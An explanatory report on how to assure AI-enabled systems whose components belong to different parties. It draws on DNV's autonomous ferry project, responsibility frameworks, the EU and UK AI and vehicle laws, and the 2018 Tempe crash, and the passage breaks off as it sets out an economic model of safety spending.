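# Assuring AI-enabled systems when different parties own the components and their interests conflict

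## What assurance is, and why split ownership makes it harder

Assurance, in engineering, means grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system is or will be true. Engineers have long sought it for oil platforms, medical devices and road vehicles, and now seek it for systems that contain AI. Assurance is easiest when one organisation designs, builds and runs the whole system, because its staff can inspect any part they doubt. With many AI products, however, one company trains a model, another builds it into a product, a third uses the product, and a public authority that owns none of it decides whether to permit that use. Each party holds part of the evidence that the whole system is safe, and each may have reasons to withhold some of it.

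Outsiders often cannot tell who supplies whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents for relationships between organisations in the AI industry and found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents. Its map omits private deals and is densest around the large model companies where the search began.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

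A claim is a statement that a system has a property somebody cares about. Evidence is material that bears on the claim, such as test records, simulation results, an analysis of the software, or a supplier's track record. An argument is the reasoning for why evidence from one set of conditions supports the claim for the intended use. An assurance case is a structured, written account of all three. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

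To support the claim that a driverless passenger ferry keeps a safe distance from other boats, engineers could run its software through many simulated crossings and show that the distance never fell below the agreed minimum. Those results support the claim only if the simulated traffic covers what the ferry will meet and the simulated sensors go wrong in the ways real ones do. So the case needs further claims about the simulator, each with its own evidence, perhaps from trials on the water. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, ask for a written justification at every such step, because without one a reader cannot judge whether the conclusion follows. Both work at DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses ships, energy installations and, more recently, AI.

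The safety case owes much of its standing to the 1988 explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people. The public inquiry concluded that a formal safety assessment should take the form of a safety case, updated at regular intervals and after any major change of circumstances. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) traces the later spread of the practice to medical devices, road vehicles and autonomous products. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the system's whole life. AI companies have been slower to adopt the practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading developers had referred to safety cases in their risk frameworks by November 2025, but adoption was limited and specialists disagreed on whether the method suits general-purpose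 models at all.

### Why a component's test results do not settle whether the system is safe

An AI component is a distinct unit of software that performs a function using a model, data and algorithms. An AI-enabled system contains or relies on at least one AI component. For example, a ferry that steers using a program that recognises boats in camera images is an AI-enabled system, and the program is an AI component. Both definitions come from DNV's guidance on AI, as summarised in *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, an article in the trade magazine Operations Engineer. According to DNV, we can understand how a component's characteristics affect people only by looking at the whole system.

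Suppose the boat-recognition program locates other vessels to within five metres in its developer's tests. Whether that is accurate enough to keep the ferry safe depends on how wide a margin the steering software leaves, how precisely the thrusters hold the ferry in a current, and how abruptly kayakers turn on that stretch of water. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry* (Glomsrud, Kemna et al., 2024) therefore treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact with each other and with their surroundings.

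Those surroundings include people. A supervisor on shore who can stop the ferry may make some sensor errors harmless if the alarm comes early enough and the supervisor is paying attention. But more human control does not always mean less risk. Operations Engineer reports that DNV's guidance accepts that software sometimes performs a task better or faster than a person, and that giving it more authority can then lower the overall risk.

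Where a system is used also matters, sometimes to people who never come near it. In their 2025 paper, McGeorge and Glomsrud discuss an example from the safety researchers Koopman and Widen, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency services. A robotaxi can keep its passengers and everyone on the street around it safe and still delay an ambulance on its way to someone else, and an accuracy score for the car's vision software would not show this.

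General-purpose models raise the same difficulty in another form. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers how a customer it calls RobotCorp could use a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for a model. The safety case was meant to be an inability case, which argues that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. But it assumed oversight of the model, so it was arguably a control case, in which safety depends on the safeguards around the model. A customer without equivalent safeguards cannot simply rely on its conclusion. An inability case that made no assumptions about oversight would be much more useful to customers. A demonstration that a model is harmless in every setting because its aims are sound would also be much more useful, but the paper identifies no such demonstration.

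A bad enough test result can rule a component out, and a good one is evidence for a claim about the component. Using that evidence to support a claim about the system requires knowing what surrounds the component, and the developer who ran the tests often does not know this.

### What each party knows, controls and cannot see

Five parties recur in projects of this kind. The table gives their usual positions, which a contract or a statute can shift.

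| Party | Typically knows | Controls | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: makes an AI component or the model inside it | Training data, test results, known weaknesses | The component's design and updates | Where customers use the component, and alongside what |
| Integrator: combines components into a working system | How the parts connect and how the assembled system behaves in tests | Choice of components, margins between them | The inside of components from other firms |
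| Operator ("deployer" in EU law): puts the system to use | The site, the traffic, the staff, everyday faults | Settings, staffing, when to suspend service | Why the system behaves as it does, and whose component is at fault |
| Regulator: sets and enforces the legal conditions for use | The law, and incidents that firms across the sector report | Permission to operate | Whatever the firms do not submit and the law does not let it demand |
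| Assessor: checks the safety case or its evidence from outside the project | Methods of testing and argument, failures in comparable systems | Its own verdict | Evidence beyond the access that the other parties grant |

One organisation may fill several of these roles. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI does research, supplies models to other firms and operates its own chatbot. The parties also want different things from a safety case. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), developers use it to show that they considered risk in design and testing, regulators use it to check compliance before approval, and audit bodies use it to keep someone accountable as one version replaces another.

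Some of the gaps in the last column come from secrecy. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes a method for government buyers, but acknowledges that it may be limited by suppliers' reluctance to share all the relevant information. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the UK government's technology department, also lists access to information among the key challenges for the market for outside assessors.

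Secrecy is only part of the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) looks at a firm that must answer to a regulator for an AI system made by others. A supplier may know about a risk and keep it confidential, but it may also be unaware that it has created one. Or the risk may arise from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only once the system is in use. When nobody knows about a risk, nobody can disclose it, so the parties need to investigate the system together, which takes more work than handing over documents.

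Making one party answerable also doesn't give that party the knowledge it lacks. McGeorge and Glomsrud give the example of early steamboats, whose boilers exploded 233 times between 1816 and 1848, killing 2,562 people. Lawmakers held the ship's owner or captain responsible, but neither knew how to prevent an explosion, and accidents continued at a high rate. They fell sharply only after engineers understood why boilers burst and new standards governed how boilers were made and run, almost a century after the first explosion.

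### The ferry, and the safety case that nobody could build

DNV met these problems when it led TRUSST, a research project on autonomous passenger ferries in Norway that St. Clair describes in *Autonomous urban mobility*. The Research Council of Norway paid part of the cost. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) owned the pilot vessel, milliAmpere 2. Zeabuz, a start-up that grew out of NTNU's research, and the company Marine Technologies were partners. The project's reference case was Zeabuz's mobility system, which includes docking and charging stations, a communication network and a remote support centre as well as the ferry. The Norwegian maritime authorities, the transport company Torghatten and the municipality of Trondheim sat in a reference group. Erik Dykoren, the head of Zeabuz, predicted that earning trust in the ferry would be as hard as designing and building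 it, and would take similar resources. Dykoren's list of those who needed convincing included passengers, other marine traffic, insurers, regulators and Zeabuz's own suppliers.

Glomsrud and colleagues concentrated on how the ferry avoids collisions during a crossing. The vessel follows a preset path and keeps its distance from obstacles by changing speed. The function depends on three technical parts and one human decision:

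- Situational awareness software turns sensor readings into estimates of where the ferry and the obstacles are, and predicts where the obstacles will go.
- The motion planning and control system uses those estimates to calculate the next setpoint, which is the position, heading and speed that the ferry should reach.
- The dynamic positioning system works the thrusters to bring the ferry to the setpoint. It is a complicated machine in its own right, but it had already gone through assurance and had a good record, so the team could leave its internals aside.
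- The party that configures the ferry enters the route and the minimum safe distance. McGeorge and Glomsrud call this party the ferry deployer; here it is the operator.

A fault in any of these can make the ferry unsafe even if the others work correctly. If the operator enters too short a distance, the planning software can meet its specification and still take the ferry too close to a kayak. The team later recorded these dependencies as assumptions and guarantees for each part.

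Before that, the team tried to outline a single safety case for the whole ferry. It had analysed who had an interest in the vessel and what could go wrong in operation, and it had simulations of the ferry's behaviour. It used a software tool, NOR-STA, to trace confidence from each piece of evidence up to the top claims. The attempt failed. McGeorge and Glomsrud report in their 2025 paper that the argument would have needed too many nodes, meaning separate claims and items of evidence, with too many complex dependencies between them. The nodes were also the responsibility of several parties "not necessarily interested in disclosing all details to each other".

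This is one paragraph in a report of practical experience. It gives no count of the nodes and no example of what anyone withheld, and its wording suggests reluctance more than refusal. The size of the case alone may have been enough to make the effort fail. Some of that size may have been avoidable, since McGeorge and Glomsrud themselves warned in 2024 that people writing assurance cases tend to clutter them with work processes and project plans that belong elsewhere. But better editing would not have solved the disclosure problem. To vouch for a single argument about the whole ferry, someone must be able to inspect all of it, and each supplier would have had to open its part to that person. The team instead divided the case into assurance modules that match each party's responsibilities.

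### DNV's recommended practice

DNV had by then set out a general approach along the same lines. Its recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), is a 73-page guide that any organisation may follow, whether it develops, sells, integrates, operates or is merely affected by an AI-enabled system. It is not a law, and it does not cover the assurance of the organisations themselves, such as their management systems. Six principles underlie it:

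- stakeholder focus: identify who has an interest in the system and attend to what matters to them
- evidence-based argumentation: set out what is known in a structured argument
- a systems approach: look for behaviour that emerges only when the parts work together
- a risk-based approach: put the effort where uncertainty could do the most damage to people's interests
- modularity: divide the system and the argument into parts that different actors can handle
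- a lifecycle perspective: protect those interests for as long as the system exists

DNV addresses split ownership through modularity. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a DNV presentation (Hafver, 2025), pairs modularity with the challenge of "distributed responsibilities", and DNV (2023) announced at the guide's launch that each actor would be able to assure its own parts. The systems approach is in tension with this, because behaviour that emerges from the whole system does not belong to any one actor's part. A project that follows the guide therefore still needs someone to look after the connections between parts.

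DNV does not appear to have revised the practice. In mid-2026 a standards catalogue still listed the 1 September 2023 edition as current, and DNV was still offering it in August. In March, DNV (2026) released a position paper that aligns with the practice and puts more weight on continuous assurance, arguing that a one-time check cannot keep up with a system that changes.

DNV also sells assurance services, and it expects that tools of this kind will "almost certainly open up opportunities for such services", according to its web page for *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*. In September 2026, DNV and the German yard Fassmer agreed to develop and classify autonomous vessels together, according to Naval Today's *DNV, Fassmer link up on autonomous naval vessels* (2026). Classifying a ship means certifying that it meets the technical rules of a body such as DNV. The 2025 paper on the ferry declares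 no competing interests, although both its authors are DNV employees and say so on the first page. Their account of why a single safety case failed may well be right, but their employer has a commercial stake in the alternative.

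## Working out who is responsible for what

Before parties can each assure their own part of a system, they have to agree who is responsible for which part. This is fairly simple for the ferry's components, since one firm writes the software that recognises boats and another builds the thruster controls. It is harder for decisions that involve several components, such as how close the ferry may pass to a kayak. People also use the word "responsible" in at least four senses, so they can agree on who is responsible and still mean different things.

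### Four senses of responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate the senses so that engineers, lawyers and officials can discuss an accident without talking past each other. All eight researchers work at the University of York, and they build on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. They start from the sentence "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", which can mean any of the following:

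- Causal responsibility: A was a cause of O, though perhaps one of many.
- Role responsibility: A's position brings a task or duty to make O happen or to prevent it.
- Moral responsibility: A caused O by choice and could have foreseen it. A deserves blame if A also fell short of the care that other people could expect.
- Legal liability: the law can punish A for O, or make A pay for it.

To be a cause of O, A's conduct only has to be a necessary element in some set of conditions that together were enough to produce O, so a dozen parties can each be a cause of one collision. Blame and liability require more than causation. In a negligence claim, for example, the court also asks whether A owed the victim a duty of care, whether A breached it, and whether the harm fell within the scope of that duty. A party can also be liable without being personally involved, as when an employer has to pay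 for an employee's wrong.

An AI component can cause a collision, and it can have the task of preventing one. But Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot bear blame or liability, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise. If the software fails to detect a boat, an inquiry into fault must therefore also examine the people and firms that designed, approved, installed and maintained the software.

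They try this out on an invented collision at sea. A person on shore is steering a crewless cargo vessel when the communication link fails, just before the vessel needs to change course. The vessel switches to autonomous operation. Heavy rain and a crust of salt on the cameras have degraded the images, so the software cannot classify the ship ahead in time. The collision kills several of that ship's crew.

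The person on shore had the task of avoiding the collision but could not do it with the link down. They are therefore not to blame for that failure, though they might be if they could have raised an alarm some other way and did not. The vessel's owner could probably have foreseen what dirty cameras would lead to. The manufacturer had judged the collision-avoidance software safe enough to install, but it is harder to say whether anyone there could have foreseen this particular failure. A lawyer for the bereaved families might well pursue whoever designed, fitted or maintained the cameras, because tracing the software's failure to a company or a person could be extremely complicated. Liability can thus fall on the party whose fault is easiest to prove, even if another party's choices mattered more.

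### A procedure, and a table for the ferry

Role responsibility is the sense that parties can arrange in advance. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, offer a procedure for doing so, to be carried out by a team that includes safety engineers, software developers, lawyers and people who know the setting:

1. List the people, organisations and AI components that are active while the system runs, with what each does and the information each relies on.
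2. Work backwards to development, and add whoever collected the data, built the tools or assessed the risks.
3. State what kind of responsibility connects each party to each task.
4. Go through the tasks with a set of prompt words: missing, partial, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated or conflicting, early or late, incorrect.

The prompts are modelled on hazard and operability studies, in which engineers go through an industrial process asking what would happen if there were too much of something, or none of it. For each problem the team finds, it works out the effect on safety and changes or adds tasks.

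The York researchers record the result as a diagram. On a small project, a table can be used instead. For safety, the most useful things to record about each decision or hazard are who performs the task, who approves the result and who can stop the system. The table below records these for a ferry crossing. The assignments are plausible illustrations and do not come from the TRUSST project.

| Decision or hazard | Performs | Approves | Can stop the ferry | Problem |
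|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the minimum distance from other boats | Operator | Nobody | Operator | Gap: nobody checks the figure against the known errors of the sensors |
| Recognising kayaks and swimmers | Developer of the situational awareness software | Integrator, on the developer's test results | Shore supervisor | Partial: the tests may not cover local traffic |
| Slowing down for an obstacle | Planning software, or the shore supervisor | Integrator | Shore supervisor | Overlap: the supervisor may wait for the software to act, or may send a conflicting command |
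| Taking over when the software fails | Shore supervisor | Operator, through staffing and training | Shore supervisor, while the radio link works | Duty without the means: no link, no control |
| Suspending the service in heavy rain | Operator | Maritime authority, through its conditions | Operator or authority | Duty without the means: only the developer knows how much rain degrades the images |
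| Installing a software update | Developer | Nobody | Operator | Gap: nobody checks the new version with the other components |

These problems need different remedies. For the minimum distance, the developer could state the largest position error to expect, the integrator could add the distance the ferry needs to stop, and the operator could then enter only a figure above that total. All three would then help set a number that one of them had been choosing alone. For heavy rain, the operator needs a threshold from the developer and a way to measure rain on the water.

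The takeover row is harder to fix by editing the table. Porter and colleagues suggest checking that a role is clearly stated, appropriate to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties. Their example of a duty nobody can meet is taking over an autonomous vehicle instantly. A shore supervisor without a radio link is even less able to take over. Better training would not help, so the integrator would have to make the ferry stop safely by itself when the link drops, and that task needs its own row.

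Some duplication is worth keeping. If both the operator and the maritime authority can suspend the service, a mistake by one matters less, provided that neither relies on the other to act. The same party should not normally both perform and approve a task. The political theorist Dennis Thompson recommended setting up separate oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different parties. Ryan and colleagues draw on his work on "the problem of many hands".

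The method has limits even when a team applies it carefully. Ryan and colleagues also tried it on a system they were developing to predict complications in patients with type II diabetes. Staff at many clinics had built up the training database over the years, and the diagram could show them only as an unspecified number of people. The researchers accept that nobody could document every decision that affects safety. Their other example reconstructs a fatal crash whose causes investigators had already established. So the method has helped to describe one accident and organise one development project, but neither example shows that projects using it have fewer accidents.

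A more basic objection is that gaps in responsibility may be a good thing. Ryan and colleagues cite the argument that a gap spares individuals unfair blame, and that handing a decision to a machine can relieve the person who used to make it of a burden. They reply that clear roles protect people better, because an engineer who can show that they did their assigned task carefully has a defence after an accident. Clear roles also seem better for safety, because if nobody has the job of checking the minimum distance, the ferry may pass too close to a kayak, whether or not anyone is blamed afterwards.

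### Agreements between customer and supplier

Car makers have bought safety-critical parts from other companies for decades, and they routinely divide the safety work in a document called a development interface agreement. ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires this agreement when a customer and a supplier share safety-related development. The two sides use it to name their safety managers, list the safety activities and who will carry out each, and settle which documents they will exchange and what technical targets the part must meet. Companies often write it as a grid showing who is responsible for each activity, who approves it, who supports it, and whom to inform or consult.

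When a car maker builds an emergency braking system around a bought-in camera unit, it works out how dangerous it would be for the car to brake hard on a motorway for no reason, and derives a safety requirement from that. The supplier designs the camera unit to meet its share of the requirement and hands over an analysis of how the unit can fail. The car maker then tests the unit in the vehicle. If the supplier finds that it cannot meet the requirement, it has to tell the car maker, so that the car maker can change the design before the car goes on sale. Such a standard may not be legally binding, but Ryan and colleagues point out that a company that departs from it can still face sanctions after an accident.

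The agreement covers less than a responsibility table should. It binds a customer and a supplier, so it leaves out the people who will drive or supervise the vehicle, and the supplier's own suppliers are bound only by further agreements. ISO 26262 is also limited to hazards caused by malfunctions. If a vision model fails to detect a pedestrian while every part works as designed, the hazard falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, and the parties have to make sure that someone takes on that work too.

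A development interface agreement also assumes that the customer can negotiate. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a different market, where firms rent AI capabilities from large cloud providers on terms that are standard, at least for small customers. The customer may depend on the provider for a critical function, but the provider depends very little on any one customer, so a small company cannot insist that the provider name a safety manager.

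### Dividing duties by statute

Legislation can assign duties that the parties would not agree on by themselves. The EU and the UK have gone about this differently.

The EU AI Act assigns duties according to a party's place in the supply chain. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to the firms that build on it. The provider of an AI system is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under their own name. If the system is high-risk, its provider has the heaviest duties, including managing risk throughout the system's life and assessing whether it conforms to the Act before sale. A deployer, the Act's term for an operator, must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Terms vary in the literature. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*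 uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle of the chain that adapts a model, and calls the Act's deployer the "user".

Article 25 of the Act moves the provider's duties when a system changes hands or purpose. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently
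- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

For example, a company that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has given it a high-risk purpose, and so becomes the provider of the resulting system in place of the chatbot's original provider. For products such as machines and toys, the manufacturer normally counts as the provider if it sells the AI safety component as part of its product, under its own name.

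The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were mostly due to take effect in August 2026, but that year EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

When the Act was still a proposal, Cobbe and colleagues objected to the way it moved these duties. A firm several steps downstream could become answerable for how someone else had trained and tested a model, even though it had no access to the model and no influence over its production. The developer, who had access, would owe nothing. The downstream firm might be tempted to declare compliance it could not check. The final text partly meets the objection by requiring the original provider to cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information.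 But this requirement does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, so a provider can bring back much of the problem by adding a sentence to its terms of use.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns duties by function, and only for road vehicles. Each authorised vehicle must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", named in a public register. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally in the places and conditions for which the government authorised it. A journey with no one in charge on board also needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during it. The entity and the operator must both be of good repute, in good financial standing and capable of doing the job.

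If the vehicle does something that would be a traffic offence with a human in control, the government may suspend or withdraw its authorisation. A person who is merely sitting ready to take over is not guilty of an offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. That protection ends if the vehicle has properly asked the person to take control and the time allowed for this has run out.

The Act also makes it a crime for a self-driving entity or operator to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold information it must provide. The penalty is a fine, and an individual can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consent to the offence are also guilty. The duty to disclose falls on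 the entity and the operator, not on a firm that only supplies a component, but anyone who deliberately destroys information to keep it from the government commits an offence.

The UK scheme is clearer than the EU's to an outsider trying to find out who is responsible. It names one entity to answer for each vehicle, and that entity has to deal with whoever made the driving model. This is possible because the government authorises each vehicle or type of vehicle before it may drive itself. No official gives permission each time a company connects a chatbot to its recruitment software, so the EU has to define roles that the parties can recognise for themselves.

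Much of the UK scheme has yet to take effect. The official online text, current to 12 June 2026, marks all of Part 1, which contains the rules on self-driving entities and operators, as not yet in force. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and that statement was still a draft when ITS UK, an industry association, published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) in September. Separate rules on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, but without the section on civil sanctions for breaking them.

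The permits add a third party, the local licensing authority, when a service resembles a taxi. The UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) sets out this authority's role, which in London belongs to Transport for London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that central government needs Transport for London's consent to grant a permit, but tests on the city's roads do not require its permission. The committee wants Transport for London to grant the permits instead. It reported in October that several companies hoped to launch a service in London before the end of the year, possibly the first in Europe. Passengers could therefore ride in driverless cars before the duties of self-driving entities and operators apply.

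### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published a detailed report in 2019 on what each party had done.

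Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her movement with each change, so it could not predict her path correctly. When it registered that a collision was imminent, it waited one second before responding, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one and seldom checked whether the remaining driver was paying attention. It had no safety division of its own and no formal safety plan.

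Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of equipment might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

The safety driver's job was to watch the road and intervene. She looked at her phone for much of the journey and took hold of the wheel just before the car struck Herzberg. Arizona had invited companies to test automated vehicles and did not require them to submit a safety plan. The safety board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

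Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber settled with the family out of court. Ryan and colleagues present eight findings about the accident in a table, listing the party concerned, its duties and its liability for each. Four findings concern Uber: its monitoring of drivers, its risk analysis, the disabled brakes and its safety culture. They count all four as contributing to the crash and list Uber's liability for each as "not tested". Volvo does not appear in the table.

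Their moral verdict is less convincing than their table. They hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but only causally responsible for the inadequate risk analysis, because staff were under heavy pressure to deliver and could not speak freely about safety. Such pressure may well excuse an individual engineer, but it is harder to see why it should excuse the company, since much of it came from within. The researchers do say that such judgements may be highly subjective.

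A table like the ferry's might have exposed the central problem before the crash. In an emergency, Volvo's automatic braking was off and Uber's system was waiting out its delay, so the task fell to one distracted person, whose warning came too late to help. No one had approved that combination as a whole. This is easy to see afterwards, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what had gone wrong when they built their model of the crash.

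The UK's protection for people in self-driving cars would not have covered this driver either. It applies to someone in an authorised vehicle who does not have to monitor the road, and she was in a test vehicle to monitor it.

### Who absorbs the blame, and what they could have known

Porter and colleagues take the Tempe driver as an example of a "liability sink", a person who absorbs legal liability for failures that began elsewhere, often because they are the easiest to sue. A related term for such a person is "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from an AI tool may likewise carry all the liability for the result, even if the hospital has encouraged staff to defer to the tool. One study they cite advises health services to use only tools that present information, without recommending what to do, until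 the law on liability for AI products has changed.

The people nearest to an accident are the most visible, while those further up the supply chain may be impossible to identify. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a party can see along its supply chain. A firm generally knows who it deals with directly, and perhaps who they deal with, but may know nothing beyond that. Whoever assesses a risk has to know both how the technology was made and how it will be used. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many supply chains nobody knows enough about both, which weakens any law that relies on a single party to assess risk.

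*Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's input. Each organisation in a chain can add instructions but cannot see those added by others, even though they all combine to shape the model's behaviour. If a company's chatbot starts to treat some customers worse than others, the company may be unable to tell whether its own instructions or another organisation's are at fault. Cen and colleagues regard mapping the links between organisations as a necessary step towards accountability, though their map does not include private deals.

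Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways to see more of the supply chain, such as tracking data as it passes between firms and requiring AI suppliers to verify who their customers are, as banks must. They expect the customer checks to reveal only one or two more steps in the chain. The problem is smaller on the ferry because the integrator chooses its suppliers and can question them. But the developer of the boat-recognition software may have started from another company's model or a public collection of images. Unless the developer mentions this, the integrator won't know that the responsibility table is missing a row.

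*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that users best understand how they will use a system, and so what could go wrong if it fails. This is a good reply to the complaint that front-line staff and operators carry too much responsibility. A ferry operator knows things that a developer in another city does not, such as when the rowing club trains and which landing stage is crowded on Saturdays. If all responsibility moved upstream, the people responsible for these hazards would never have seen them. The paper would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, while holding the others to account according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

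Operators know the context, which is a reason to give them duties that depend on it, such as staffing the supervision centre and suspending the service, but not to hold them responsible for how an image classifier handles a swimmer in the rain. The same distinction fits the Tempe crash, where the driver could have watched the road and did not, but had no control over the delay in the software.

There is less agreement on how much responsibility each party should bear. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes tracing the human decisions that shaped a system, including its training objective, training data, deployment and monitoring after release. Each party's responsibility then depends on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. This makes it difficult for a developer to blame the model alone. But a person can choose a training objective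 deliberately with no idea that it will contribute to a collision, and under the York criteria, someone who could not have foreseen the harm is not to blame for it. Hilbert allows for this by reducing responsibility where the harm was hard to foresee, and lists the division of responsibility among a system's many contributors as a gap in existing law.

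## Finding where the parties' interests conflict

Even when a project assigns every task, some may go undone because a party can gain by doing its task badly or keeping quiet about the result. Suppose the developer of the ferry's boat-recognition software must report how much rain degrades the software's images. It may also be bidding for an order in a rainier city, where a poor figure would lose it the sale. This could affect the ferry even if the developer never lies, because it can keep putting off the test.

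### Mapping who gains, who pays, who knows and who gets hurt

DNV recommends mapping the stakeholders, their concerns, and the applicable standards and regulations as part of the assurance process. It expects this to help the parties identify competing interests and reach compromises. But a list of concerns can hide a conflict, since two parties may share a concern and disagree about who should pay to address it. For example, the ferry's developer and operator both want to avoid collisions, but each would prefer the other to buy the extra sensor.

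A project can extend the stakeholder map to bring out such conflicts:

1. List everyone who builds, buys, runs, checks or insures the system, and everyone it could hurt, whether or not they have a contract with anyone.
2. For each of them, write down what they gain if the system enters service, what they spend on safety, what they know that the others cannot easily find out, and what they lose in an accident.
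3. Look for parties that make a decision about safety but would bear little of the harm, and for parties that hold information others need and would lose by sharing it.
4. Ask what each of these parties would probably do if nobody checked, and note the answer beside the relevant task in the responsibility table.
5. Change the payment, move the decision to another party, or arrange for evidence from someone with less at stake.

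The list of parties should be long at first. Zeabuz's list for the ferry included municipalities and the owners of transport systems. St. Clair adds that the project wanted to know whether citizens feared that seafarers and shore workers would lose their jobs, or expected new jobs in places such as the remote-control centre. Jobs and safety are connected, because the number of ferries each shore supervisor has to watch affects both wages and the chance of a collision.

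The entries below are plausible illustrations for the ferry.

| Party | Gains | Spends on safety | Knows better than the others | Loses in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the boat-recognition software | Sales to this integrator and others | Training data, tests | When the software misses boats | Reputation, and compensation up to any cap in its contract |
| Integrator | Sale of the ferry, further orders | Tests of the whole vessel, spare sensors | Near misses during trials | Reputation, orders, perhaps compensation |
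| Operator | Income from crossings | Supervisors, cancelled crossings | How often staff ignore alarms | Permission to operate, compensation |
| Maritime authority | Credit for a successful new service | Inspectors' time | Incidents at other firms | Public trust |
| Assessor | A fee, and perhaps the next contract | Its own staff and tests | How thorough its checks were | Reputation |
| Passengers | A quicker journey | Part of the fare | How they behave on board | Possibly their lives |
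| Kayakers | Nothing | Nothing | Where they actually paddle | Possibly their lives |

Kayakers have the most to lose and no part in any of the negotiations. Every other party could be satisfied with a smaller safety margin, so somebody has to represent the kayakers. Usually that is the maritime authority, although an authority that has publicly supported the ferry has its own interest in the ferry's success.

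### Four things the parties fight over

The conflicts in such a map mostly concern one of four things:

- Safety spending: one party would pay for an improvement and another would get most of the benefit. A better training set costs the developer money and saves the integrator a sensor.
- Disclosure: a party would lose by revealing what the others need to know. A frank list of the software's failures helps the integrator set its margins, but also gives it a reason to ask for a lower price.
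- Permitted use: the supplier wants to limit where or how people use its component, and the operator wants to decide for itself.
- Blame: each party arranges its records, warnings and instructions so that an accident will look like someone else's fault.

One decision can involve all four. To set the amount of rain at which the ferry must stop, the developer has to pay for tests in the rain, and the results may embarrass it. A low threshold will force the operator to cancel many crossings. If the developer sets the threshold far lower than its tests justify, the operator will be tempted to ignore it, and will then be blamed for any collision on a wet day. Here the conflict makes the written limit too cautious and may still lead the operator to run the ferry in unsafe conditions.

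Distinguishing the four helps because they call for different remedies. Sharing the cost of the tests may settle the argument about spending, but it gives the developer no reason to publish a bad result. Some disagreements are technical gaps rather than conflicts of interest. For example, if two firms measure the distance to a kayak from different points on the hull, they can resolve the difference by agreeing on what each component must guarantee.

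### How a weak safety rule can reduce safety

Conflicts over spending are the easiest to analyse mathematically. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI technology and a specialist that adapts it for a particular market. In the ferry project, the specialist would be the integrator. Both can spend money on safety, and customers pay more for a safer product.

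The simplest version of the model treats safety as a single number. The developer brings the technology to safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. The product earns revenue of rβ₁, of which the developer receives the share δ and the specialist the rest. Each party's cost rises with the square of its own contribution, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones expensive:

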